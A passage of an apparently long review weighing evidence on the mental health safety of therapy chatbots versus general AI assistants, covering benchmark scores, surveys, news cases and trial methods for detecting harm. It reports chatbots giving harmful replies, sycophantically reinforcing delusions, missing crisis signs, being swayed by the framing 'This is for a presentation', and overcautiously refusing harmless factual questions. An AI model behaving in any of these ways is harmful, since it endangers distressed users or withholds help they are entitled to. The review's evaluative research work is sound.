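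The differences between models were much larger. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02, almost the best possible score. GPT-5 came second with 3.02, and Grok 4 did worst. Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 scored in between. Newer versions were generally safer than older ones from the same company, except for Grok.

Claude did best in the main test, but Claude models also played the user and graded the conversations, which could have favored it. The researchers therefore tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 again with GPT-5 in both roles. It scored 1.9, still better than any other model had scored in the main test. They didn't repeat the whole test for the other eight models, but GPT-5.2 regraded all 810 conversations, and its scores closely matched the original ones (a correlation of 0.91).

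Human doctors agreed much less. The researchers paid 27 doctors to rate single exchanges, and their ratings correlated at only 0.41 with each other and 0.49 with the LLM's. Of the ten who described their specialty, none was a psychiatrist. A psychiatrist on the research team agreed more closely with the LLM about whole conversations (0.73), but he had also helped write the user profiles. This much disagreement makes a single reply's score unreliable, but an average over 90 conversations is far more stable, so the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 is probably real.

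Two of the researchers do paid work for Microsoft, whose assistant, Copilot, was not among the nine.

### A therapy model takes the same test

The code for SIM-VAIL is public, and Hull and colleagues ran it on Ash. Lower scores are safer:

| Concerning behavior (1 to 10) | Graded by Claude Opus 4.5 | Graded by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ash | 1.39 | 2.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.02 | 2.55 |
| Median of the nine general models | 4.48 | 5.47 |

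Ash did much better than a typical general model. But the main grader scored Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly higher than Ash, and the other grader scored Ash higher by only 0.08 points, too little to matter. A model can therefore do very well on this test without being built for therapy.

All nine general models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models usually did better, so a test of current assistants might well narrow the gap between Ash and the median. Ash and the general models all ran without the crisis classifiers and other safeguards included in the finished products.

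Hull and colleagues also gave Ash ten scenarios involving delusions, hallucinations, suicidal thoughts, OCD and mania. The scenarios came from a 2025 study in which Moore and colleagues examined general models and commercial therapy bots. Moore's team concluded that LLMs could not safely replace mental health providers because they expressed stigma and responded inappropriately.

Ash replied to each of the ten scenarios 100 times. It passed 87.7% of the time, which Hull and colleagues describe as within the range for human therapists, but more than 120 replies failed. The confidence interval is narrow (85.5% to 89.6%), but it covers only these ten prompts and gives little indication of how Ash would handle others. The paper gives no comparable figure for a current general assistant.

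### Ash against six other general models

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) compared Ash with six general models on four existing tests. Four of the paper's six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

Two of the tests were too easy to show differences between the systems. All seven refused almost every plainly dangerous request and almost every multi-turn attempt to get them to describe suicide methods.

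A third test used prompts about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, and drugs. The table shows how often each system gave a potentially harmful reply:

| | Suicide and self-harm | Eating disorders | Substance abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 0.4% | 8.4% | 9.9% |
| GPT-5 | 12.0% | 18.0% | 31.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.0% | 58.0% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.0% | 54.0% | 45.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 12.5% | 35.1% | 4.1% |
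| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.2% | 40.1% | 19.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 12.7% | 38.1% | 24.5% |

Ash gave the fewest harmful replies in every category except substance abuse, where DeepSeek V3 gave fewer. The researchers then added the sentence "This is for a presentation" to the prompts. Ash's rate of harmful replies on suicide and self-harm rose from 0.4% to 10%, close to the rates for Gemini 3 Flash (10.5%) and GPT-5 (13%). Anyone can type that sentence, so the 0.4% overstates how well Ash protects a determined user. On substance abuse, the same sentence raised DeepSeek's rate to 43%, compared with 8.8% for Ash.

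The fourth test had 30 questions about suicide, which clinicians had sorted by risk. On high-risk questions, Ash, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 3 Flash never gave a direct answer, while the three GPT models gave one between 34% and 79% of the time. On medium-risk questions, Gemini 3 Flash gave direct answers less often than Ash (13% versus 18%).

The GPT models always answered very-low-risk questions directly, but Ash did so only about 5% of the time. So a worried parent who asks a harmless factual question about suicide would probably get more from ChatGPT. Ash showed no sign of refusing too much in SIM-VAIL, but the users there were talking about themselves, which is the kind of conversation Ash was trained for.

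These results are good evidence that Ash's model is less likely than several general models to give dangerous information. But the researchers didn't include Claude, the strongest general model in SIM-VAIL. They also tested the models without the extra protections in ChatGPT and other consumer products.

### Wysa and two school apps

Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* tested five finished products between January and April 2026. Researchers used accounts for children aged 8 to 15 and had more than 3,100 exchanges with the apps about everyday stress, psychosis, self-harm and suicidal thoughts. Psychiatrists from Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab reviewed the transcripts.

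| Product | Risk for teenagers | Assessment published |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Meta AI | Unacceptable | November 2025 |
| Wysa | Unacceptable | May 2026 |
| Alongside | Low | May 2026 |
| Sonar | Minimal | May 2026 |

Wysa often missed warning signs that were clear only together. A tester said that vomiting made them feel better and later mentioned red marks on their knuckles, a known sign of self-induced vomiting. Wysa offered breathing exercises and asked how the tester felt about the changes in their running and eating. It also praised weight loss after a series of such hints. Its crisis protocol started only when a tester named a laxative. When another message described seeing the future, a possible sign of psychosis, Wysa called it "a fantastic source of inspiration and creativity".

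Even when Wysa detected a crisis, users could exit the crisis protocol by choosing "You misunderstood". Letting people correct crisis software makes sense because it produces many false alarms. But Wysa changed the subject without asking anything further, and a frightened 13-year-old might well deny what they had just written. On another occasion, Wysa asked a tester to make a safety plan and couldn't find the plan later the same day.

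Common Sense Media found similar failures in the general assistants, including missed warning signs and poor referral to human help. The matching ratings for Wysa and ChatGPT show that a therapy app can have serious failures of the same kind. The assessment describes patterns and examples without measuring failure rates, so it can't establish whether the two fail equally often. The ratings are also weaker evidence about an adult in a crisis because they apply to teenagers and cover matters such as privacy and fairness.

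The two school apps did better largely because people were involved. At Sonar, trained coaches send every message and the AI only suggests replies, so it isn't really a therapy chatbot. Alongside uses a chatbot, and its software made a serious mistake too, labeling at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None". But in the simulated crises, staff from both services contacted an adult responsible for the child within 15 minutes of the first disclosure.

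Common Sense Media argues that the lower ratings come from these choices about human help, not from better AI. The Alongside error supports this, although clinicians wrote that chatbot's prompts, which may also have helped. Common Sense Media (2026) discloses that the institute behind the assessment gets some funding from companies whose technologies it evaluates, but states that they have no say in the results.

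### Scores from companies that sell the tools

Some companies advertise their VERA-MH scores. Spring Health, which sells mental health care to employers, helped lead the test's development and then tested its own AI. In *How We Measured the Safety of our Mental Health AI*, Mathew reports that it first scored 76 out of 100, higher than general models. The company then improved the support its AI gives while a person waits for a clinician, and the score rose to 82. The Path, a therapy start-up, claims its model scored 95, compared with 65 for the best consumer chatbots, according to AI Productivity's *New AI Therapy App Claims 95 on Mental Health Safety Benchmark*.

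These numbers are hard to interpret. Belli and colleagues report a grid of 20 percentages for each chatbot instead of a single score. They also warn that a company could adapt its product to the 100 invented people, who don't change between tests, or publish only its best result. Spring Health's AI also has a narrower purpose than ChatGPT because it helps people prepare for their first session with a therapist.

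Companies' tests have produced conflicting results on which general model is safest. At the company mpathic, 50 clinicians designed 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall score and that GPT-5.2 stood out for consistently avoiding harmful replies. Yet GPT-5.2 gave harmful replies to 29% of the suicide and self-harm prompts in the study by Ash's maker. A model may respond carefully to someone who is visibly distressed but still answer a bare request for information. GeekWire adds that GPT-5.2 wasn't always proactive enough, so a model that avoids harm may still not offer much help.

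All the models in mpathic's tests did worse on eating disorders than on suicide, especially when the user presented the problem as dieting or fitness. Wysa had the same weakness.

Rosebud, which makes an AI journal, tested 28 models on five single messages that hinted at suicidal thoughts. Every model except Gemini 3 failed at least one critical test, according to Rosebud's *Introducing CARE*. The test can expose problems, but five messages are far too few to rank 28 models.

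Torous and other researchers have also developed MindBench.ai, a platform for evaluating language models in mental health care. It could help buyers rely less on companies' own figures.

### Do the scores predict safety for real people?

*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) points out that clinical tests of general chatbots are becoming more common, but that none has been proven to predict safety or outcomes for high-risk users.

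Real users can be harder to understand than simulated ones. Stamatis and colleagues describe an Ash user whose private code used shapes and symbols for self-harm and colors for the level of risk. When the user later wrote only in code, Ash's safety classifier didn't trigger. In SIM-VAIL, doctors rated 80% of the simulated messages as broadly plausible or genuine, but plausible messages aren't necessarily typical. Belli and colleagues note that their simulated users mostly reflect life in the United States and write only in English.

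In other ways, the simulations are harsher than ordinary use. SIM-VAIL's simulated users were trying to make the chatbot fail, which most people who talk to a chatbot about their problems aren't doing. The failure rates therefore don't carry over to ordinary users, as with OpenAI's deliberately difficult tests.

A safe reply also doesn't guarantee that the person stays safe. A chatbot gets credit for offering a helpline whether or not anyone would call it, and Common Sense Media didn't assess whether teenagers follow such advice. A bad reply doesn't always lead to an injury either, since the user might ignore it or a friend might phone in time.

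The products also keep changing. Two of the five apps that Common Sense Media tested, Earkick and Youper, disappeared from app stores during the assessment, despite a reported total of more than 3 million users. The newest general models in the tests described here, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, already have successors. For a fairer comparison, people who sell neither kind of product would need to test current versions of both at the same time, with all safeguards switched on.

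## What harms are known from general assistants used for support?

According to a poll by KFF (2026), a health policy organization, 16% of American adults (roughly 40 million people) asked an AI chatbot about their mental health in the year to early 2026. By comparison, the Therabot trial gave its chatbot to 106 people. If general assistants harm even a tiny share of the people who confide in them, the number harmed could be large, but researchers have no good way to measure that share.

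### How many people, and why

KFF's poll covered 1,343 adults, most of them from a panel run by the polling firm SSRS. Among those under 30, 28% had asked AI about mental health, compared with 8% of those over 50, according to HAP, a Pennsylvania hospital association. These figures don't distinguish someone who once asked about the side effects of an antidepressant from someone who tells ChatGPT about their despair every night.

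In November 2025, McBain, Cantor and colleagues surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 for *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026). They estimate that 19.2% of this age group had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% in their previous survey, which used slightly different wording. Of those who had asked, 43% did so at least once a month, about 6% did so daily or almost daily, and nearly two-thirds had told nobody. The researchers didn't ask which chatbot people used, and their examples included the companion service Character.AI as well as ChatGPT and Gemini.

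In a much larger survey in England, *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents*, Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues (2026) found a much lower figure: 2.7% of 24,132 students had used a general assistant for mental health support in the past year. These students saw AI in a list of places to get support, alongside websites and specialist services, while the Americans answered questions about chatbots, so a girl who had asked ChatGPT how to calm down before an exam might say yes to the American question and no to the English one. The American question also covered respondents' whole lives instead of one year, and McBain's team asked it at least six months later, when more people were using AI.

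Estimates from other surveys vary even more. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites a review in which estimates ranged from 3% to 70% of AI users, and the reviewers' own estimate was about 27%. Younger children use chatbots too. In a Common Sense Media survey covered by NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), most children said they used chatbots for homework and when they felt stressed, lonely or anxious.

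Most people in KFF's poll who used AI for health information wanted quick advice, and about one in five said cost or difficulty getting care was a major reason. Hao Yu, who worked on the American youth survey, said that AI is patient and available at any hour without an appointment (Powell, 2026, *AI use surging for mental health help among young people*).

*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* surveyed 202 people who had recently struggled with their mental health and had sought comfort or advice from AI. Most were already getting clinical care, and the most common reason for turning to AI was not wanting to burden other people. This is worrying because one psychological theory of suicide holds that feeling like a burden contributes to the wish to die.

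People who use AI for support also tend to be more troubled than those who don't. In the English survey, students who had ever self-harmed had 1.39 times the odds of using it, and those who were often lonely had 1.58 times the odds, after adjustment for other differences. A simple comparison of users with nonusers would therefore make general assistants look harmful even if they had no effect. Among the students who used AI for support, 92% had also had support elsewhere and 46% had used formal services, so most weren't replacing other help.

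### What researchers randomized, and what people chose

A randomized trial can avoid this problem, but only for the factors researchers assign at random. In a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Fang and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT. They randomly assigned people to type or use one of two voices, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations, but participants chose how much time to spend using ChatGPT.

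*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) reports that the random assignment made no significant difference. But people who chose to use ChatGPT more ended up with worse social and emotional outcomes and were more dependent on it.

That second finding is only a correlation, although it comes from a randomized trial. Someone might talk to ChatGPT for two hours every evening because they are lonely, or become lonely because they spend those hours with it, and the data would look much the same. Every group in the trial used ChatGPT, so the results can't show how people would have fared without it. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, add that in this trial and a related study, the link between heavy use and bad outcomes came from a subset of the most isolated participants.

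Research on adolescents supports the idea that distress comes before dependence on chatbots. In a study summarized by Diel and colleagues, 3,843 adolescents were surveyed twice. Anxiety and depression in the first survey predicted dependence on chatbots in the second, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. Two surveys could easily miss a harm that builds up slowly, and a meta-analysis of 21 papers by Dong and colleagues found that loneliness and chatbot use were linked in both directions. Heavy use is therefore a reasonable warning sign of distress, but there is much less evidence that it causes distress.

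It is also unclear what the dependence questionnaires measure. Many are adapted from scales for phone or internet addiction, and nobody has checked them against a clinical assessment. Diel and colleagues cite a study of 1,000 chatbot users in which 76% had mild to moderate dependence, but some of these scales don't distinguish emotional reliance on a chatbot from relying on it to write emails.

In the trial with 60 Afghan women, Sahab and colleagues randomly varied the chatbot's instructions, and the supportive version did better than plain GPT-4. But the trial is weak evidence that a general assistant causes harm, because scores also worsened in the waitlist group, and an hour of chatting is too short for dependence to develop.

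Sahab and colleagues also found that women whose writing style more closely matched the chatbot's improved more. The study didn't randomly assign style matching either, so women who were starting to feel better may have written more like the chatbot because its tone was positive.

The two trials that compared ChatGPT with therapy chatbots lasted three and four weeks. In both, ChatGPT users were no more depressed at the end, on average, than people who got no intervention.

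### OpenAI's figures on its own users

Besides the million or so weekly users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent (0.15%), OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. If ChatGPT has 700 million weekly users, the number that Dohnány and colleagues give, that is about half a million people and another million. (Diel and colleagues describe the suicide figure as covering delusions too, but OpenAI counted them separately.)

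These figures include people who were in distress before they opened ChatGPT. In a 2023 government survey that McBain and colleagues cite, 20.4% of American high school students had considered attempting suicide. The 0.15% is far lower, partly because it covers a single week and counts only explicit signs, and presumably also because many people with suicidal thoughts never mention them to ChatGPT. Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026) note in *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts* that the share of people who would take such thoughts to a chatbot is unknown.

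The estimates also depend on OpenAI's own software, and no outsider has verified them. If the software wrongly flagged one user in 2,000 for psychosis or mania, those errors would make up about 70% of the 0.07% estimate.

Emotional attachment is the closest of the three to a harm that ChatGPT itself might cause, but Diel and colleagues caution that a bond with a chatbot can be good for someone. A widower who enjoys telling ChatGPT about his day and a student who has stopped seeing her friends could both count as attached. None of the three figures measures what happened to people afterwards.

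### Deaths, lawsuits and delusions

News reports describe much worse outcomes. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) searched mainly Google News and analyzed 71 articles from September 2025 to January 2026. The articles covered 36 cases in which someone had a psychiatric crisis around the time they were using a chatbot. ChatGPT appeared in 51 of the articles and Character.AI in 10.

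The paper's abstract gives suicide as the outcome in "35/61" cases, or 57%, but the 61 must be articles because there were only 36 cases in total. A death that ten newspapers covered would therefore count ten times. The search terms included "suicide", "psychosis" and "hospitalization", so the team was unlikely to find milder harms. Chung and colleagues say that their percentages describe news coverage, not the risk to users.

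The articles rarely included the evidence a doctor would want. The researchers recorded the type of evidence for 61 of the 71 articles. Of those 61, 34 relied on chat logs or screenshots, and one relied on a police or medical report. The person's history of mental illness was missing or unclear in 38 of the 71 articles, and only four mentioned any other explanation for what had happened.

At least 42 of the articles mentioned a lawsuit. In several suits, families allege that a chatbot reinforced a relative's suicidal thoughts before the relative died. Families also accuse companies of negligent design, such as poor filtering or a failure to step in during a crisis. Diel and colleagues note that courts have not yet ruled on these allegations.

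A lawsuit can produce better evidence than a news article because a court can order a company to hand over complete conversations. A log of a chatbot encouraging someone to die is strong evidence of a dangerous reply, whatever else contributed to the death. But a verdict covers one person, a settlement may leave the cause undecided, and neither can show how often chatbots give such replies.

Chatbots could plausibly make delusions worse by agreeing with them. Developers train assistants partly on human ratings, and people tend to prefer replies that agree with them, which can make a model sycophantic, or too ready to agree. Dohnány and colleagues describe a feedback loop that could follow. For example, a man might suggest that his coworkers are plotting against him, and the chatbot takes the idea seriously. He comes back more certain and adds new details, and the next reply builds on everything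 he has written. The researchers compare this loop to *folie à deux*, a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other.

Researchers ran 300 simulated conversations in which one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played the user and another played the chatbot. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. But the researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, and no human took part, so the simulation can't show how often this happens to real people.

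Two members of the team treat patients in Britain and report similar patterns in people with emerging psychosis or mania. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a review of 35 sources, gathers other clinical reports, though the search was for detailed and representative accounts and wasn't systematic. A doctor's report usually has better medical information than a news article, but it can't show whether the patient would have become ill anyway. Diel and colleagues note that people in the early stages of psychosis often look up their delusions on search engines. Some patients' illness may likewise first become visible in their conversations with a chatbot.

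### Twenty-two kinds of harm

In a review published in August 2026, Diel and colleagues searched for research on every kind of mental health harm linked to LLM chatbots and included 119 articles. Their list of 22 kinds of harm comes from only 32 of these articles, all of which were essays, editorials or other papers without new data.

The harm these 32 papers mentioned most often was poor protection of private data (13 papers), followed by invented facts and bias (12 each). Nine mentioned the danger to people with suicidal thoughts or severe illness. One raised the risk that a company might suddenly shut down a chatbot people depend on. These counts reflect what researchers worry about, which may be only weakly related to how often each harm occurs. Diel and colleagues say that the frequency of these harms and their effect on users remain unclear.

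The full set of articles has few studies that could fill this gap:

| Subject | Articles | Most common type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Harms in general | 32 | Papers without new data (32) |
| Use for mental health support | 29 | Tests with invented messages or users (18) |
| Overreliance in thinking and studying | 15 | Correlations (5) |
| Emotional dependence | 36 | Correlations at one point in time (19) |
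| Delusions and psychosis | 7 | Papers without new data (6) |

The tests with invented users show that assistants can give harmful replies, but not whether anyone acts on them. Diel and colleagues found one survey of regular users about harmful content, which suggested that such experiences were uncommon. The best experimental evidence of harm comes from a few experiments that have little to do with emotional support, in which people who had handed a mental task to a chatbot did worse on later tasks.

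Much of the research on dependence is also about companion apps rather than general assistants. Replika users described the chatbot expressing intense needs of its own. When Soulmate, another companion app, shut down, users interviewed by Banks and colleagues compared the loss to a death. These accounts are weak evidence about ChatGPT because OpenAI doesn't offer it as a partner, although some people treat it as one.

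### What users say about the benefits

Diel and colleagues deliberately left out studies of benefit, so their review can't show whether the harms outweigh the benefits. Most users surveyed think the advice helps. In the American youth survey, 91.7% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice found it at least somewhat helpful. In England, 55.9% called it helpful and 12.8% unhelpful. Part of the gap comes from the answer choices. The Americans could choose "somewhat helpful", as two-thirds did, while English students with mixed feelings could choose "neither helpful nor unhelpful".

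A high rating doesn't prove that the advice was good. McBain and colleagues suggest that young people may like the advice partly because chatbots flatter them. In England, 63% of users still wanted more support than they had. Okechukwu and colleagues take this as a sign that AI may be meeting only part of the need.

Dohnány and colleagues report that some users say a chatbot has reduced their suicidal thoughts. In the survey of 202 adults with mental health concerns, reported benefits were common across the group. But people with suicidal thoughts in the past year reported more harmful behavior by the AI, and more reliance on it, than those without. They may have received more harmful replies because they raised more dangerous subjects.

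People with more severe problems were also less keen for a chatbot to escalate a crisis. This is a problem for any safeguard that needs their consent, such as ChatGPT's alerts to a trusted contact. None of these surveys include people who had died or were too ill to fill in a questionnaire.

### Why nobody can calculate a harm rate

Suppose that ChatGPT has 700 million regular users and no effect on suicide whatsoever. If its users die by suicide at roughly the worldwide rate, about 10 per 100,000 people a year, the number of deaths among them would be:

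700,000,000 × 10 ÷ 100,000 = 70,000 a year

That is more than 1,300 a week, and some of these people would have told ChatGPT about their despair. Journalists could therefore find dozens of deaths that followed conversations with ChatGPT even if it were harmless. If ChatGPT raised or lowered the risk by 1%, it would cause or prevent about 700 deaths a year, and the 36 cases in the news are compatible with either.

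News reports and court records also don't record deaths that were prevented. Someone who phones a friend in a crisis because ChatGPT suggested it has no reason to contact a journalist or a lawyer.

To detect a change of 1%, researchers would need a very large group of similar people who don't use ChatGPT. Users and nonusers already differ in loneliness, depression and self-harm, and researchers can adjust only for the differences they measure. It is also uncertain how many of the people most likely to come to harm use chatbots. There are few estimates of use among psychiatric patients, according to *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*.

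Comparing these numbers with a trial's gives absurd results. In Limbic's trial, 37% of the app group reported at least one adverse event. Dividing the 36 news cases by 700 million users would make ChatGPT look about seven million times safer than Limbic Care. Using OpenAI's figure of a million people a week with signs of suicidal planning would make ChatGPT look far more dangerous, because Limbic's trial excluded anyone who reported being at risk of self-harm.

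## How do trials record harm, and could they detect a difference?

A randomized trial could show whether general assistants harm more people than therapy chatbots do, which news reports and company estimates can't. The researchers would need to look for harm in the same way in both groups and enroll enough people. The trials that compared ChatMind and Nancy with ChatGPT used symptom scores as their main outcomes, and both were too small to compare harms.

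### How often researchers report harm

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials* (Linardon, Fuller-Tyszkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) found that only 55 of 171 trials of mental health apps (32%) reported on adverse events. Trials were more likely to report on them if they enrolled people with schizophrenia or tested an app that monitored symptoms, presumably because the researchers expected problems and prepared to record them.

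Across 13 app groups, 6.7% of people deteriorated (95% interval 4.3% to 10.1%). The odds of deteriorating were 0.79 times as high with an app as in a control group (0.62 to 1.01). At that ratio, if 8.3% of a control group deteriorated, 6.7% of the app group would too (5.3% to 8.4%).

This is fairly reassuring about apps in general, because the interval nearly rules out an overall increase in deterioration. But Linardon and colleagues searched in May 2024, before the main trials of generative therapy chatbots came out. Such figures also miss people who get worse and stop answering questionnaires. And the overall rate can hide harm. Suppose eight people in 100 would get worse without an app. If the app prevented three of those cases but made two other people worse, seven would deteriorate and the app would look protective.

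Research on younger users has the same gap. Munir, Dallison and colleagues (2026), in *How have contemporary studies evaluating self-help digital mental health interventions*, reviewed 37 studies of programs that people aged about 10 to 24 use on their own. Twelve described how the researchers assessed adverse events, and eight reported adverse events as an outcome. One team, testing an insomnia program, described a method but reported no findings, while another, testing a program for rumination, reported findings without describing a method. The XiaoE trial neither described a method nor reported findings.

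*Identifying and Categorizing Adverse Events in Trials of Digital Mental Health Interventions* (Gómez Bergin, Valentine and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the protocols and main results of 23 trials in people with a diagnosed disorder. Six trials reported adverse events in their main results, seven reported that there had been none, and two treated the question as not applicable. In some trials that reported no events, participants had left for reasons that other trials would have counted as adverse events, including serious ones.

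A trial that reports no adverse events should arouse some suspicion, because it is hard to believe that nothing bad happened to any participant. Munir and colleagues cite an estimate that more than one in ten participants in randomized trials have an adverse event. In *Mind-body internet and mobile-based interventions for depression and anxiety in adults*, a review of online programs for people with chronic illnesses, nine of the 18 studies that mentioned adverse events reported none. In the others, between 2% and 11% of participants had one.

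### What the comparisons with ChatGPT recorded

Kuta and colleagues write that "no safety incidents or adverse events were reported" in the ChatMind trial. The measures they list are questionnaires about symptoms and well-being, and none includes a question about adverse events.

When Limbic's researchers asked people every week whether anything bad had happened, 37% of the app group reported something within six weeks. The 104 people using ChatMind or ChatGPT had no recorded events in three weeks. If each of them had only a 9% chance of such an event in that time, the chance that none would have one is about one in 20,000. At least one person almost certainly did, and the most likely explanation for the lack of reports is that nobody asked them.

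The trial also monitored the two groups differently for crises. ChatMind's software looked for mentions of suicide or self-harm and directed the user to a national helpline. For the ChatGPT group, the researchers relied on ChatGPT's own safeguards, and participants only had to confirm each week that they had done their conversations. A suicidal message to ChatMind could therefore leave a record with its maker, while the same message to ChatGPT would presumably stay in the participant's own account. In a larger trial, this could make ChatMind look more dangerous only because its users' crises were more likely to be recorded. The researchers also excluded people in psychiatric treatment to reduce the risk of distress, which made a crisis less likely in either group.

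Zhu and colleagues don't mention adverse events in their abstract for the Nancy trial. They already have the PHQ-9 scores, though, so they could still count how many people in each group got worse by, say, six points.

The other comparisons provide even less evidence about harm. The Afghan trial was too small and too short to detect it. Clinicians compared language models with and without Limbic's cognitive layer and judged how well each avoided harm, but only from transcripts, which don't show what happened to the users afterwards.

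### Waiting for reports or asking for them

Researchers can collect reports of adverse events passively, by recording whatever participants choose to tell them, or actively, by asking everyone the same questions at set times. Suppose a chatbot encourages a woman to confront her sister about an old grievance. The sisters stop speaking, and the woman sleeps badly for two weeks. She probably won't email the research team about it, but she might mention the quarrel if a weekly questionnaire asks whether anything bad has happened. Asking whether she regrets following any of the chatbot's advice would also tell the researchers that the chatbot had encouraged the confrontation.

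*A flexible module-based cognitive behavioral therapy for gaming disorder*, the protocol for a trial of therapy with human therapists, combines several methods of recording harm. The therapists see participants every week and record any problems they notice or hear about. Regular questionnaires detect worsening symptoms, and at the end of treatment participants fill in the Negative Effects Questionnaire, which asks about unwanted effects of therapy. The researchers check again three months later. Their definition of a serious event includes a suicide attempt, a hospital stay or a worsening that requires extensive extra care.

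A chatbot trial has no therapist to notice that someone has stopped washing or seems frightened. Munir and colleagues point out that a program without human support depends on users to recognize and report problems, which may be difficult for the people in most trouble. In the trials they reviewed, Gómez Bergin and colleagues found some statement about adverse events for nine of the 11 programs with human support, compared with six of the 12 with remote support or none. Trials of the supported programs didn't report more events, however, so human support doesn't guarantee a more complete count.

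Careful questioning can reveal distress caused by a good treatment. *The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions* describes a 2016 trial of online CBT for people preoccupied with flaws in their appearance. Mild adverse events, mostly increased anxiety and lower well-being, affected 32% of the CBT group and 13% of a group that received supportive therapy. After three months, the problems remained in only four people, all in the CBT group. Two of them blamed their anxiety and poor sleep on exercises that made them face their fears.

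If a therapy chatbot sets such exercises and a general assistant doesn't, the therapy chatbot could cause more short-term distress and still be the better treatment. A trial should therefore record how severe each event was and how long it lasted, as well as how many people had one.

Researchers must also ask both groups the same questions. If staff read only the therapy chatbot's conversations, as they did in the Therabot trial, they will find more problems in that group regardless of which chatbot is safer.

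### Did the chatbot cause it?

Researchers usually classify a recorded event by how serious it was, whether it was related to the treatment, and whether anyone could have expected it. Of the 23 trials in the review by Gómez Bergin and colleagues, six addressed seriousness, no more than five addressed relatedness, and two addressed expectedness.

Suppose a man with bipolar disorder stops taking lithium after a chatbot agrees that he no longer needs it. Three weeks later he is in the hospital with mania. The timing and the transcript suggest that the chatbot contributed. But he might have stopped taking lithium twice before the trial, and he might have asked the chatbot only after deciding to stop. Reviewers would have to weigh this evidence, ideally after talking to him and his family. An independent committee is better placed to do this than the chatbot's maker, and it should read the transcript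 with the product's name removed.

Randomization makes some of these judgments unnecessary. If 12 people in one group and three in an equally large group are hospitalized, chance is an unlikely explanation, even if nobody can tell which admissions the chatbot caused. Researchers who count only events they consider "directly related" lose this advantage, because the comparison then depends on their opinion of each case. They should publish all the events in each group and give their opinion on causation separately.

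The 36 cases that Chung and colleagues gathered from the news had no comparison group, so nobody can judge them in this way.

The standard definitions of adverse events don't help much because they were written for drug trials. A birth defect counts as a serious event, but the end of a marriage after bad advice usually doesn't. Some researchers have called for broader definitions that include major life changes and a need for extra treatment. Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed 21 chatbot studies and found that only two formally monitored adverse events.

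### Harms that symptom scores can miss

Some of the harms people fear from chatbots would barely affect a depression score, at least at first, so a trial would need to look for each of them separately.

| Possible harm | Example | How a trial could look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Bad advice | A chatbot suggests stopping an antidepressant overnight | Ask whether people acted on advice they regret, and review samples of conversations |
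| Reinforced delusions | A chatbot agrees that the neighbors are listening through the wall | Interview participants about unusual beliefs, and ask a relative too |
| Dependence | Someone stops calling friends and consults the chatbot about every decision | Record time spent with other people, and follow participants after access ends |
| Delayed care | Someone feels reassured and puts off seeing a doctor | Compare the dates of medical appointments in each group |

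Asking a relative matters because a person with a delusion may report that the chatbot has been very helpful. Dependence could also look like success for months, with high satisfaction, heavy use and lower depression scores. Torous and his fellow editors warn in *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities, Revisited* that harm from AI can accumulate slowly over long conversations as a person forms an attachment. A three-week trial would probably miss such harm.

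People can also be harmed by relying on a chatbot for something it can't do. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* gives the examples of turning to a chatbot instead of a professional in a crisis and believing that it has clinical authority. The second mistake might be more common with a product sold as therapy. Someone who would double-check ChatGPT's opinion on medication could trust the same opinion from an app with "therapist" in its description.

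Generative chatbots add a practical difficulty because two people in the same group don't get the same treatment. If one participant in 500 gets a dangerous reply, a group of 100 will probably not include anyone who does.

### How many people a trial would need

Suppose Kuta's team had asked all 44 people in the ChatMind group about harm, and that each had answered no. The true rate of harm could still be well above zero. If each person has a probability p of being harmed, the chance that all 44 escape is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 44 times. The largest rate that would still produce a clean record one time in 20 is the solution to:

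(1 − p)⁴⁴ = 0.05, so p ≈ 6.6%

Dividing 3 by the number of people approximates the upper limit on the true rate, which is 6.8% for 44 users. No events in this group is therefore compatible with a true rate of nearly 7%. If only the 28 people who completed the follow-up survey had answered the question, the limit would be about 10%.

Comparing two chatbots takes many more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between harm rates p₁ and p₂, the number needed in each group is roughly:

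n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Suppose 6.7% of people deteriorate with a general assistant, the average that Linardon and colleagues found for apps, and a therapy chatbot halves that to 3.35%. Then:

n = 7.84 × (0.0625 + 0.0324) ÷ 0.0335² ≈ 660

| Harm rate with one chatbot | Harm rate with the other | People needed per group | Expected cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 200 | 40 and 20 |
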